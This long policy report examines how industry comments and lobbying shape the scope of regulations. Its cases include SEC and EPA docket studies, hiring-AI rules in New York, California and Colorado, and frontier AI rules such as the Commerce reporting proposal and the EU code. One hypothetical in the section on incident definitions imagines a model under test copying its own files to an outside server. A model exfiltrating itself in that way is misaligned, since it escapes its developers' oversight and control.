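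Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Comments that Count*, found a similar advantage in the SEC's rules on corporate governance. The SEC cited letters from public companies more often than other letters and was more likely to make changes in line with them.

Citations alone are a poor measure of a commenter's success. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 to see whether agencies had changed the binding text when they cited a comment. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that in about two-thirds of cases they had not. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy.

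That two-thirds can include successes, because a commenter who likes the draft gets what it wants when nothing changes, as Workday did when it asked New York to keep its December wording. An agency can also cite a letter in support of an edit it had already decided to make, so the other third may include changes that commenters did not cause.

Success also depends on what a commenter asks for. Stuart Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* examined rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when the commenter only wanted clearer wording, and much less often when the request was substantive. Agencies answered legal objections in the most detail but rarely changed the policy in response. Clarity and substance are hard to separate in scope definitions, because an agency that clarifies how much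 a score must matter before a rule applies may exempt hundreds of tools.

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, studied individual provisions instead of whole rules. They used language models to extract 12,243 obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties, from drafts by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They matched comments to these obligations and compared each obligation with the final text. The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the others.

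Part of that gap probably reflects differences between rules, since the EPA may rewrite controversial rules more heavily throughout. Within the same rule, heavily discussed obligations had 1.54 times the odds of revision, but the uncertainty range was 0.83 to 2.87, so there could be no effect. Which side commenters took also made no clear difference. The EPA revised 62.3% of the obligations that had at least one opponent and 68.3% of those that had at least one supporter.

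Most of the obligations that the EPA revised had drawn no comments. Fan and Yao's figures imply that the EPA revised about 6,330 obligations, while commenters addressed only 684. Even if the EPA revised all 684, about 89% of its revisions had no matching comment. Fan and Yao suggest other causes, including White House review, second thoughts among technical staff, statutory deadlines and the threat of lawsuits.

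The 89% figure is probably too high. More than half of comments to the EPA consist only of an attached file, and Fan and Yao recovered the text of only a sample of these. Organisations often file this way, so detailed industry letters may have addressed some obligations that appear to have drawn no comment. The count of revisions also includes minor rewording. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that somebody asked for every change between a draft and a final rule.

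### Before the draft and after the comments

Firms can influence a rule long before the comment period. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution issued between 1994 and 2009. Law students recorded every letter, fax and meeting listed in each docket's index, with its date and the side it came from. For each significant comment that the EPA discussed in a final rule, they also recorded whether the agency had weakened the rule, strengthened it or declined to change it.

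Wagner and colleagues chose to study the EPA because it has a reputation for resisting gifts, job offers and cosy relationships, so any tilt towards industry in its rules was more likely to come from the rulemaking process itself. They argue that industry's dominance at the less visible stages affected the substance of the rules. Their counts of contacts are incomplete because the EPA did not have to log contacts before it published a draft. The number of contacts is also a rough measure of influence, since one meeting with a senior official may matter more than fifty faxes.

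Kimberly Krawiec's 2013 study of the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks from trading on their own account, found a similar imbalance in finance. Banks and their representatives held most of the meetings that agencies logged before proposing the rule. Meeting logs are good evidence of access, but it is hard to tell from them whether a meeting changed the draft.

A newer study compares the two stages directly. In *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker describe using a language model to read more than 65,000 letters on 417 rules that the SEC proposed between 1995 and 2024. They matched each answer in a letter to the question the SEC had asked, then checked whether the writer agreed with the draft and with the outcome. Firms agreed with the draft 64% of the time, compared with 39% for retail investors (individuals who invest their own money).

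The next table compares writers who answered the same question. It shows how many percentage points more or less likely each group was than the average letter writer to agree with the SEC.

| | Firms | Retail investors |
|---|---|---|
| Draft text | 7.9 higher | 7.1 lower |
| Provisions the SEC adopted | 1.2 higher | Slightly lower |
| Provisions the SEC dropped | 8.8 lower | About 7 higher |

Firms therefore had most of their advantage before anyone filed a comment on the draft. Early lobbying could explain this. Firms that had met SEC officials were about 7 points more likely to agree with the proposal, and 15% of firms' answers came from writers who had met them, compared with 1% of retail investors'. But the SEC may agree with firms for its own reasons, and it may prefer to meet people who already share its views. Downing and colleagues do not claim that letters or meetings caused the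 outcomes.

The last row suggests that retail investors had more success in stopping provisions than in shaping them. Downing and colleagues attribute this partly to procedure, since an agency facing strong objections may find it easier to abandon a provision than to rewrite it and risk a lawsuit. The SEC's withdrawn rule on investment analytics doesn't fit the average, because in that case brokers and advisers wanted the proposal dropped.

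Lobbying continues after the comment period. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 rules that went through White House review. Rules were more likely to change during review when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. A business group that fails to get a change through its comments can therefore raise the issue again with officials who did not write the rule.

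Yackee (2006), in *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, studied 40 rules and 1,444 comments and found that interest groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention. Attention from the president had no such effect. In California, the legislature's attention instead added to business influence, as 18 legislators signed a letter that CalChamber had drafted.

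Some rules change after the agency has finished them, when firms sue and the agency settles. Wagner and colleagues recount an example from the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, in which 267 individuals and groups commented on an EPA rule about wood preservatives but only three groups went to court. Two environmental organisations that had been very active during the rulemaking stayed out of the lawsuit, which undid changes they had won. Settlement talks may be common, since Coglianese found that parties voluntarily dropped nearly half of the challenges to EPA rules filed in the main federal appeals court for such cases between 1979 and 1990, before any judge held a hearing.

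### Information capture, step by step

Firms do not need secret meetings to dominate a rulemaking. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how they can do it in the open, through the amount and complexity of the information they supply. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The agency must consider everything that commenters send, and nothing limits how much they send. Courts, by contrast, cap the length of briefs and exclude evidence that would waste time.
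2. Regulated firms have both the technical facts and a reason to file them all. If a firm leaves an objection out of its comments, it usually cannot raise that objection in court later.
3. Everyone else has to read the growing record. This is hardest for public interest groups, which have small budgets and struggle to interest donors in technical details.
4. Some of those groups drop out. The agency then loses the people most likely to catch a weak claim, and the remaining threats of litigation come mostly from industry.
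5. Agency staff give way on some points, especially when a deadline is close.

Suppose a draft rule and its supporting studies run to 5,000 pages and the comment period is 60 days, or about 42 working days. An analyst who reads 60 pages a day would get through about 2,500 pages, so an advocacy group with one analyst would have to respond after reading half the record. A trade association with five analysts could finish in 17 working days and spend the rest of the period writing.

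Wagner argues that this can happen even when firms are not trying to manipulate anyone and officials want a strict rule. An agency can add to the problem by publishing a draft that outsiders cannot follow. The theory applies best to technical rules whose costs fall on a few well-funded companies and whose benefits are spread thinly across the public.

Agencies do need much of this information. Wagner is concerned about details that a comment doesn't need to make its point, but officials often can't tell which details matter until they have read them.

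Wagner's proposed remedies include having judges defer more to an agency when a balanced range of groups took part, and letting officials develop ideas before any interest group is involved. The second would conflict with state laws such as Colorado's, which require agencies to consult interested parties early.

### What commenters cite in AI dockets

Tran and colleagues looked for signs of information capture in federal AI policy. They collected 2,664 substantive comments from 40 dockets, which included requests for information as well as proposed rules. They used language models to find every source commenters cited, then compared types of commenter after adjusting for comment length.

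The ratios in the table come from their main regression. The last column multiplies each ratio by the model's estimate of about four citations for a business comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of equal length | Expected citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 times | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 times | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 times | 8.6 |
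| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 times | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 times | 2.5 |

The differences were larger for some kinds of source. In a second regression, universities cited research articles at nearly eight times the rate of businesses, and civil society organisations cited them at about three and a half times the business rate. Businesses relied mostly on websites.

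These results count against the simplest version of information capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with more references than anyone else can supply. Tran and colleagues are more cautious, reporting little support for the idea that comments alone allow information capture.

The category "business" leaves out much of what businesses do in a docket because trade associations and coalitions have their own category. These groups cited legal sources at about three times the rate of individual companies. Associations such as CalChamber, CCIA and SIFMA made many of the arguments about scope in California and Colorado. A company can send a short letter about its own experience and leave the legal arguments to its association.

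A citation count also misses the information that gives companies the greatest advantage. If a developer writes that a proposed test would delay each product by three months, it may have no source to cite, because only its own engineers know how long the delay would be. Officials may find that claim harder to check than one that cites sources. Wagner's account also includes phone calls, meetings and follow-up memos, which Tran and colleagues did not study.

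Companies' own work made up 15.6% of the research they cited, while the share for universities was 40.3%. But 64% of companies' self-citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet gone through peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities. Many important AI results first appear as preprints, but officials have fewer outside checks to rely on when they assess them. Thirty-eight commenters, including companies, universities and civil society groups, accounted for 55% of all self-citations.

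Tran and colleagues measured the evidence that commenters supplied, not its effect on rules. Many of the 40 dockets have not led to a regulation, so there is often no final text to compare with the comments. A company that cites four sources may persuade an agency even when a university that cites ten does not.

### Why a matching edit does not prove a cause

A final rule may include an edit that a trade association requested without the request having caused it. If an association asks for ten edits and six appear in the rule, both the association and its critics could be wrong to count all six as wins.

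Agencies rewrite much of their proposed text regardless of who asks for changes. According to a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, about 57% of the obligations in proposed Treasury rules survive in recognisable form, compared with about 19% at the Interior Department. If an industry association objected to ten provisions chosen at random, Treasury would rewrite or drop about four of them and Interior about eight, even if nobody read its letter. A change in the direction a commenter requested is better evidence of influence than a change to a provision it objected to, but when an edit can only narrow or widen a definition, it will often go in the requested direction by chance.

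Industry may also influence a rule without filing a comment. Scholars have long thought that officials moderate their rules in advance to avoid trouble with politicians and courts, according to another post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, which discusses Rachel Potter's book *Bending the Rules*. If an agency omits a strict provision because it expects industry to sue, a researcher who compares the draft with the final text will find no change and may conclude that industry had no effect.

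The opposite strategy, proposing a stricter rule than the agency wants, makes industry look more powerful than it is. An agency that wants an audit every two years could propose one every year, wait for complaints and then appear to concede. Wagner and colleagues consider whether the EPA did something like this, starting with very strict proposals because it expected pressure. Commenters can also ask for more than they want so that the compromise suits them.

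In California, businesses, a board member and the Governor all wanted narrower ADMT rules. If any one of them had stayed silent, the others might still have been enough to get the rules narrowed, so the change may have no single cause.

An agency that responds only to good arguments can also appear biased. Suppose businesses make 100 requests and other groups make 10, and 40% of each side's requests are sound. An agency that accepts every sound request and rejects the rest will make 40 changes for businesses and four for everyone else. Businesses will have won 91% of the changes even though the agency treated both sides alike. The other groups may still have a grievance because they lacked the staff to make more requests, but the problem would then be unequal capacity to take part.

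The cleanest test of whether comments influence rules would require an agency to ignore a random half of them, which would be illegal. Researchers can instead compare similar provisions in the same rule, as Fan and Yao did, which holds the agency, statute and political climate constant. Dated agency documents can also help rule out possible causes, as they did for the Governor's April letter and California's main cuts. Neither method can detect unrecorded private requests.

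### What it takes to prove capture

Even if a comment caused a change, that would establish influence but not capture. Sidney Shapiro, in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, treats the Deepwater Horizon oil spill as a fairly clear case of capture because regulation failed abjectly and the companies involved had considerable influence over the agency. Shapiro warns that other cases are harder to judge, since an agency may adopt a policy that industry favours without being captured.

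Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), set a demanding standard for proving capture, in which a critic has to establish every item on a checklist.

| Item | What the critic has to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest | What the rule should achieve for the public, stated clearly enough that evidence could prove the critic wrong | People disagree about a rule's purpose |
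| Shift | The policy moved away from that goal and towards what the industry wanted | The result depends on the starting point |
| Intent | The industry was trying to bring about that shift | Firms may want a change for several reasons |
| Action | The industry did something effective enough to have plausibly caused a substantial part of the shift | Other pressures may have been enough |

A docket is most useful for showing what commenters wanted, as when an association's letter asks an agency to strike "assist" from a definition. Sending the letter is also an action, but a critic still has to show that it affected the rule.

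Many accusations of capture fail on the first item. A critic who defines the public interest as the broadest possible rule will find capture in every exemption, including one for spam filters. A testable definition would be more useful, such as "applicants should be able to find and correct errors that cost them a job". The critic would then need to find out how often the exempted tools make such errors and whether human reviewers catch them.

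For the second item, the critic has to choose a baseline. New York's human-involvement test narrowed considerably compared with the council's law, but not at all compared with the second draft. The statute is usually the better baseline, because an agency may have written the draft with bargaining in mind. But if the statute is vague, the critic and the industry may both claim that it supports them.

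Wagner's theory does not fit easily with the last two items. Information capture can occur when firms do nothing more than answer the agency's questions thoroughly while their opponents run out of money. The public may lose as much as it would from deliberate manipulation, but a critic could not show that anyone intended the shift. An agency that passes Carpenter and Moss's test may therefore still have written a one-sided rule, and punishing misconduct would not fix it. Funding groups that cannot afford to take part, or limiting how much anyone can file, would be more useful.

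## What the cases have in common and what they predict for frontier AI rules

Of the seven scope definitions in this table, five became narrower or disappeared, one became wider and one hardly changed.

| Rule | First wording | Latest wording | Who asked for the change | Agency's reason | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, human involvement | Tools that "substantially assist or replace" judgment | Sole reliance, greatest weight, or overruling a human conclusion | Unknown for most of it; software firms welcomed the deletion of "or modify" | "To ensure greater focus" | The law's phrase was vague and needed a definition |
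| New York City, techniques | Only tools refined by cross-validation or with training and testing data | No such condition (wider) | HireVue, Fred Oswald | To expand the scope | Staff could have spotted the loophole themselves |
| California privacy | Facilitating a human decision, wholly or partly | Replacing or substantially replacing it | CalChamber and other business groups | Consistency with other jurisdictions, simpler implementation | A divided board, the Governor's concerns, fear of lawsuits |
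| California employment | "Facilitates human decision making" | The same, "regarding an employment benefit" | CCIA and the Future of Privacy Forum wanted a "substantial" role and did not get it | The rules restate existing law | A broad definition added little cost |
| Colorado | A factor "capable of altering the outcome" | A factor that affects the outcome and is more than de minimis, under the more lenient standard | SIFMA, US Chamber of Commerce | None for preferring one standard | A tight deadline, and a rule that is easier to defend |
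| Health records (HTI-1) | Tools the vendor's software "enables or interfaces with" | Tools "supplied by" the vendor; labels end in December 2026 | Record vendors, for the 2023 change | For ending the labels: clinicians rarely opened them | Limits on the agency's authority, then a new administration |
| SEC analytics | Any method that predicts or guides investment behaviour | Withdrawn | Brokers, advisers and their associations | No intention to finish the rule | A court ruling, then a new administration |

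These rules attracted attention because companies fought over them, so they are a poor guide to definitions that nobody contested.

In New York, Colorado and both California rulemakings, the agency refused the narrowest wording that businesses requested. Businesses were better at moving a definition in their direction than at dictating it. Opponents got everything they could have wanted only in the SEC's case.

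The agencies also offered little evidence about how people use the software, such as how often reviewers catch its mistakes. Outsiders can more easily check whether the rules are consistent with other rules, and California's are only partly consistent. In May 2025 the CPPA added Colorado's privacy regulations and the Civil Rights Council's employment text to the list of documents it had relied on. But the Council's definition covers software that merely "facilitates" a decision, which is closer to the wording the CPPA was giving up. The CPPA may have used the Council's text for some other provision.

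### Two minutes with a CV

Suppose software trained on past hires gives a candidate 41 out of 100. A recruiter who understands the score and has the authority to ignore it reads his CV for two minutes. She finds nothing decisive, follows the score and rejects him. This is close to how employers ordinarily use such tools. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* pointed out that employers typically do not use them for final decisions.

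| Text | Is the tool covered? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| New York City law, 2021 | Probably | Whether the score "substantially" assisted her |
| New York City, September 2022 draft | Yes, if the score outweighed the CV or changed her view | How she weighed the two |
| New York City, final rule | Yes, if the score outweighed the CV or overruled her view | How she weighed the two |
| California privacy, 2023 draft | Yes | The score facilitated her decision |
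| California privacy, November 2024 | Yes | The score was a key factor |
| California privacy, final | Probably not | Whether two minutes counts as analysis |
| California employment, every draft | Yes | The score facilitated her decision |
| Colorado, 2024 act | Yes | The score could have altered the result |
| Colorado, Standard 1 | Probably | She recorded no judgment before seeing the score |
| Colorado, Standard 2 (October 2026 draft) | Probably not | Whether the CV counts as substantial other information |
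| GDPR, Article 22 | No on the usual reading, possibly after the SCHUFA ruling | How strongly she drew on the score |

All four American rules started from wording that covered, or probably covered, this recruiter's tool. Only the employment rules still clearly cover it. The best evidence for New York's starting point is in the exemptions. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) exempts tools that do not "automate, support, substantially assist or replace" human decisions and do not materially affect people. The word "support" suggests that the council had advisory tools in mind.

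In California, the CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) gives the example of a score that a human reviewer uses "as a primary factor", which is close to the recruiter's case. Six months later, that case probably fell outside the rules.

The tests also give employers different incentives. In California, an employer whose software automatically rejects 1,000 low scorers has ADMT duties. The software probably drops out of scope if a recruiter reads each of their CVs for two minutes, which takes about 33 hours and costs roughly $1,300 at $40 an hour. In New York, reading the CVs makes no difference unless the CV then counts for at least as much as the score. Under the employment rules, it doesn't affect scope.

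Candidates are not guaranteed much protection when a tool is in scope, either. California's privacy rules apply only to businesses above certain size or data thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, as Zweifel-Keegan explains. Employers also do not have to offer an opt-out or a human appeal if they use the tool solely to assess a candidate's ability to do the job and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

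Unlike the hiring rules, HTI-1 and the SEC's proposal had no human-involvement test, so it would not matter how long a doctor spent reviewing a readmission score or a broker spent reviewing a ranking of funds. Frontier AI rules are more like these two than like the hiring rules, because they mostly regulate a model before anyone has used it on a particular person. Their scope therefore depends on the size of the model, who developed it and which events trigger a report, much as the scope of the hiring rules depends on the word "assist".

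### The capture checklist, applied twice

California's privacy definition is the strongest candidate for regulatory capture among the seven, and California's employment definition is the weakest.

| Item | Privacy definition | Employment definition |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest | Testable: the agency itself found in 2024 that heavy reliance on software can harm people | Testable: employers should not discriminate, with or without software |
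| Shift | Clear, from a "key factor" to use without human involvement | Almost none |
| Intent | Clear: CalChamber (2025) asked in writing to limit the opt-out to decisions without human involvement | Clear: CCIA asked for a narrower test |
| Action | Substantial: comments, and a letter drafted for legislators to sign | Comments, which did not move the test |

Even the privacy case remains unproved. The definition moved towards what industry wanted, but whether it moved away from the public interest depends on how often reviewers who meet California's three conditions reverse a wrong rejection. Nobody has that figure, though the regulator could collect it after the rules begin to apply in January 2027. If it turned out to be low, a critic would still have to show that business pressure was a substantial cause of the change, because a board member's objections and the risk of litigation might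 have been enough.

The definition of capture is also hard to meet. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes a definition under which industry must direct regulation away from the public interest "consistently or repeatedly". One rulemaking can hardly satisfy that, although the CPPA's later rules may. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, list innocent reasons a rule might match an industry's wishes, including that the public wants the same thing. In ProMarket, Carpenter describes capture as a spectrum from weak to strong and suggests measuring the public interest by what the statute says. The statute voters approved mentions profiling without limiting it to full automation, so by that measure the privacy rules moved away from the statute. But the rules still impose duties that business opposed, which would make this weak capture at most.

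The employment case fails at the second item. The Council did narrow its coverage of vendors, but a critic would have to argue that the right baseline was the May 2024 draft, which covered firms with no part in hiring decisions.

Complaints from the losing side don't help much in choosing between these readings. In *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) used 41 Food and Drug Administration regulations and guidance documents and found that people who lose are more likely to call the process captured. In California, both camps complained about the same rules.

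### Does the pattern carry over to frontier AI?

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* in January and February 2024, before the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Most of the experts worried about weak rules or none, although public debate at the time often assumed that large developers wanted strict rules to keep out competitors. Only three interviews touched on firms using regulation against rivals, and one expert said barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured American policy.

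The interview sample is small and includes no one who was working for a developer of general-purpose models at the time, so it records what outsiders suspected. It is most useful for understanding how influence works. Experts named agenda-setting (deciding what the debate is about) in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. Nine mentioned "information management", usually withholding facts about a model, and only one mentioned information overload.

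That last contrast matters for Wagner's theory of information capture, in which firms overwhelm an agency with detail. Withholding would instead leave regulators with too little to read. The relatively low citation counts that Tran and colleagues found in businesses' comments suggest withholding rather than overload. So does the size of the last comment round on California's privacy rules, which produced 575 pages from 70 entities, according to Consumer Watchdog. One analyst reading 60 pages a day could finish them in ten working days.

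*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorts capture into 27 mechanisms and identifies 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common mechanisms involved shaping the public story, typically by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, and evading or contesting existing law. The articles were published around four events: the final EU AI Act negotiations and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The counts therefore reflect what journalists found worth reporting during those weeks. A dispute over which computations count towards a threshold would rarely make the news, so the study probably understates the pressure that changes definitions. It also cannot show that the reported conduct changed any rule.

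Industry will probably have more influence over frontier rules than over hiring rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that make regulatory capture more likely: rapid innovation, an information gap between industry and regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. Concentration gives each firm more reason to lobby. If a narrower definition saves an industry $10 million and five developers share the saving equally, each gains $2 million, enough to pay for a team of lawyers. If 5,000 employers share it, each gains $2,000, and most would leave the lobbying to an association.

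Fast change also weakens the agency. Tran and colleagues found that 41.9% of the research that commenters cited in AI dockets had not yet been peer reviewed. Officials who wait for settled evidence may end up regulating models that nobody uses any more, but acting sooner often means relying on the developers for evidence.

Frontier developers disagree among themselves. Companies that release their models' weights want exemptions that their closed competitors don't need, and developers and deployers each gain if the other has to comply. Other industries also have a stake. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that AI will threaten education, healthcare, finance, law and the media, all of which have influence of their own. The paper argues against a central regulator, but it also implies that AI developers would not be the only industry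 trying to shape the rules.

No group opposing industry on hiring rules was as specialised as the safety organisations that now follow frontier AI. Britain and the United States also have government institutes that run their own tests on models. Testing narrows the information gap between government and companies for the models the institutes can examine, but it reveals much less about what happens inside a company between training and release.

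Public attention protects the scope of a rule less than one might expect. Many people have a view on whether governments should regulate powerful AI, but few will notice if "could cause" becomes "caused" in a definition. California's privacy rules drew far more political attention than its employment rules, yet the privacy rules narrowed more.

The pattern will probably carry over best where only the developer has the facts, as with internal use and incidents. It will probably be weakest for the compute threshold, because outsiders can estimate a model's training compute and anyone can see when the threshold changes.

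### Where pressure should fall

Schuett doubted that anyone could define the general intelligence of an advanced system precisely enough for a statute, and suggested using narrower capabilities, such as the ability to improve itself repeatedly. A compute threshold avoids this problem by counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates that count by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds a threshold of 10²⁵ but not one of 10²⁶.

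A rule can also narrow over time if its threshold stays the same. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, developers could match a model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations after three years using 4.5 × 10²⁴, which is below both thresholds. A company that wants less regulation may then argue for keeping the threshold where it is. If developers instead spend ever more compute, ordinary models will exceed the threshold and the same company will ask to raise it.

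When a company modifies an existing model, it can be unclear whose training operations count toward a threshold. Suppose a second company trains the same model further, with 10²⁴ operations, to make it better at finding software flaws. The total is 3.7 × 10²⁵ if all the model's training counts, but 10²⁴ if only the second company's training does. Under a threshold of 10²⁵, the second company would have duties only if all the training counts.

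Suppose a model under test copies its own files to an outside server and engineers delete the copies within an hour. The developer would have to report this if the rule defines an incident as an event that "could have caused" serious harm, but not if it covers only events that "caused" it. Under the narrower definition, the regulator would probably never learn of it.

Developers will probably ask for narrower wording on these points, so the predictions in the next table are about what they will get.

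| Part of the rule | Prediction | Closest precedent | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | The number survives, but the final text adds a condition, such as minimum revenue, or counts fewer operations | California kept the term ADMT and narrowed what it meant | The final threshold covers more models than the draft, over developers' objections |
| Who is a developer | Duties settle on the company that trained the model, and hosts and suppliers drop out | HTI-1's move to tools "supplied by" the vendor | The final text adds duties for firms the draft left out |
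| Internal use | Companies report privately on internal models, with little or nothing made public | California kept risk assessments for worker profiling but dropped the notices | Internal models carry the same public duties as released ones |
| Modified models | Small modifications fall outside, even if they add a dangerous ability | New York's gap for points systems that a manager designs | The final text covers modifications by their effect, whatever compute they used |
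| Incidents | Actual harm or a "material" contribution replaces possible harm | Colorado's move from a factor that could alter the outcome to one that does | Near misses stay reportable after developers object |

The threshold prediction is not entirely blind, because the experts in Wei and colleagues' study had already described attempts to raise the EU's compute threshold and widen its exemption for open-source models.

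A few correct predictions would also be weak evidence. If five definitions were each as likely to widen as to narrow, and changed independently, all five would narrow by chance about 3% of the time, and at least four would narrow about 19% of the time. Five changes in a single bill are even weaker evidence, because one political bargain could produce them all.

In New York, most of the narrowing preceded the first draft, and the SEC study found firms' advantage largely in place before anyone commented. Agenda-setting, the experts' most common answer, also happens early. At least half of the narrowing in a frontier rule should therefore occur before the public can comment on a draft. Researchers can test this prediction only if there is an earlier official text to compare with the draft, such as a statute, a leaked draft or an advance notice. If the first public draft is as broad as that text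 and the cuts come afterwards, the prediction is wrong.

Whether an agency narrows a rule or drops it probably depends mainly on who can stop the agency from dropping it. Lawmakers or voters had ordered California's privacy agency and Colorado's Attorney General to write rules, and both agencies made concessions on wording but continued the rulemaking. The SEC's proposal and HTI-1's labels relied on general powers, and neither survived a change of administration. California's Civil Rights Council also relied on general powers but finished its rules, with the same governor in office throughout.

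Frontier AI rules that a statute requires are therefore likely to narrow, while discretionary rules are likely to be withdrawn or repealed once an unsympathetic administration takes over. This prediction would be weaker if an agency abandoned a required rule because of industry opposition, or if a discretionary rule on frontier developers survived such a change of administration with its scope intact.

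## Frontier AI rules so far, checked against the predictions

Companies have had input on four sets of rules for frontier AI. The US Commerce Department proposed a reporting requirement in 2024. The European Union published a code of practice in 2025, with guidelines on which companies it covers. California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws. The White House finished a federal testing framework around August 1, 2026.

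The predictions drawn from the earlier cases were most accurate for California's law. They got the timing of the changes in Europe wrong. Most of them cannot be tested on the two federal instruments, because the Commerce proposal never became final and the government has kept the testing framework secret. The table therefore has no column for the framework.

| Prediction | Commerce proposal | EU code and guidelines | California law |
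|---|---|---|---|
| The compute threshold keeps its number but gains a condition or counts fewer operations | No final text | Mostly failed: the main number stayed with no new condition, and a lower one rose tenfold | Held |
| Duties settle on the company that trained the model | No final text | Little to test: the AI Act had already put them on providers | Held |
| Companies report on internal models privately, if at all | No final text, but the draft did this | Held | Held |
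| Small modifications fall outside | No final text, but the draft did this | Held | Unclear |
| Reportable incidents require actual harm | Not covered | Failed in part | Mostly held |
| At least half of the narrowing comes before public comment | Mixed | Failed | Not a rulemaking |
| Required rules narrow, and discretionary ones die under a new administration | Held | Held | Not a rulemaking |

A "held" here is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, since most of these events were already public when the predictions were made.

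### The Commerce Department's reporting proposal

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11. A company would have had to notify the bureau each quarter if it was training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to do so within six months. It would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions about the training, the security of the model's weights and the results of safety tests.

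The proposal also covered anyone who acquired a computing cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had a network faster than 300 gigabits per second. A cluster running at a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second would reach 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days.

The bureau expected the rule to apply to between zero and 15 companies and to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. If there were 15, each would have spent about 333 hours a year, a small burden for a firm that can afford such a training run.

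The draft defined "dual-use foundation model" at length, and the definition included models that someone could easily modify to do dangerous things. But the duty to notify applied to "any AI model training run" above the threshold, so a company could not have avoided it by arguing that its model was harmless. A dispute over the meaning of "dual-use" would therefore have mattered much less than one over the threshold.

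The thresholds had already changed before anyone could comment. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, on which the proposal rested, set interim limits that covered clusters in a single data centre with a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. The bureau narrowed the definition by raising the speed to 300. It also dropped the single data centre requirement, which widened the definition, because a company could otherwise have avoided it by splitting a cluster between two buildings. The order's lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, 10²³ operations, moved to a separate survey. Companies could give the bureau information during this period through a compulsory survey it sent to likely developers in January 2024, but the proposal does not connect their answers to these changes.

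The draft matched two predictions from the start. It covered models that a company never released, and the law required the bureau to keep companies' answers confidential. It also applied the threshold to each training run, so a company that used 10²⁴ operations to make an existing model better at finding software flaws would have had nothing to report.

Comments closed on October 11. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, submitted on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to using compute thresholds. Compute measures the size of a training run and not the danger of the result, which is the usual objection to such thresholds. But the bureau wanted notice of runs up to six months ahead, and nobody can test the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. A capability test could have supplemented the threshold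 after training but not replaced it.

The presidential election came 25 days after the comment deadline. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as unfinished in mid-November. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* recounts. The proposal also relied on the Defense Production Act, which remained in force, so the new administration could probably still have finished the rule.

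This fits the prediction about discretionary rules, and the case resembles the SEC's withdrawn rule on investment analytics. The outcome suited opponents of the rule, but their letters don't explain it, since Trump had campaigned on repealing the order. If AI companies helped bring about the result, they most likely did so by supporting a candidate, and dockets don't record that kind of support.

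### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. It adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The act left the details to a code of practice. The code came out on July 10, 2025, after three drafts and a delay from May, according to *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a note by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Signing is voluntary and the code itself adds no binding obligations, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the act.

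Independent experts chosen by the European Commission wrote the EU AI Code of Practice in four working groups. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. The companies that build the models also met separately with the groups' chairs.

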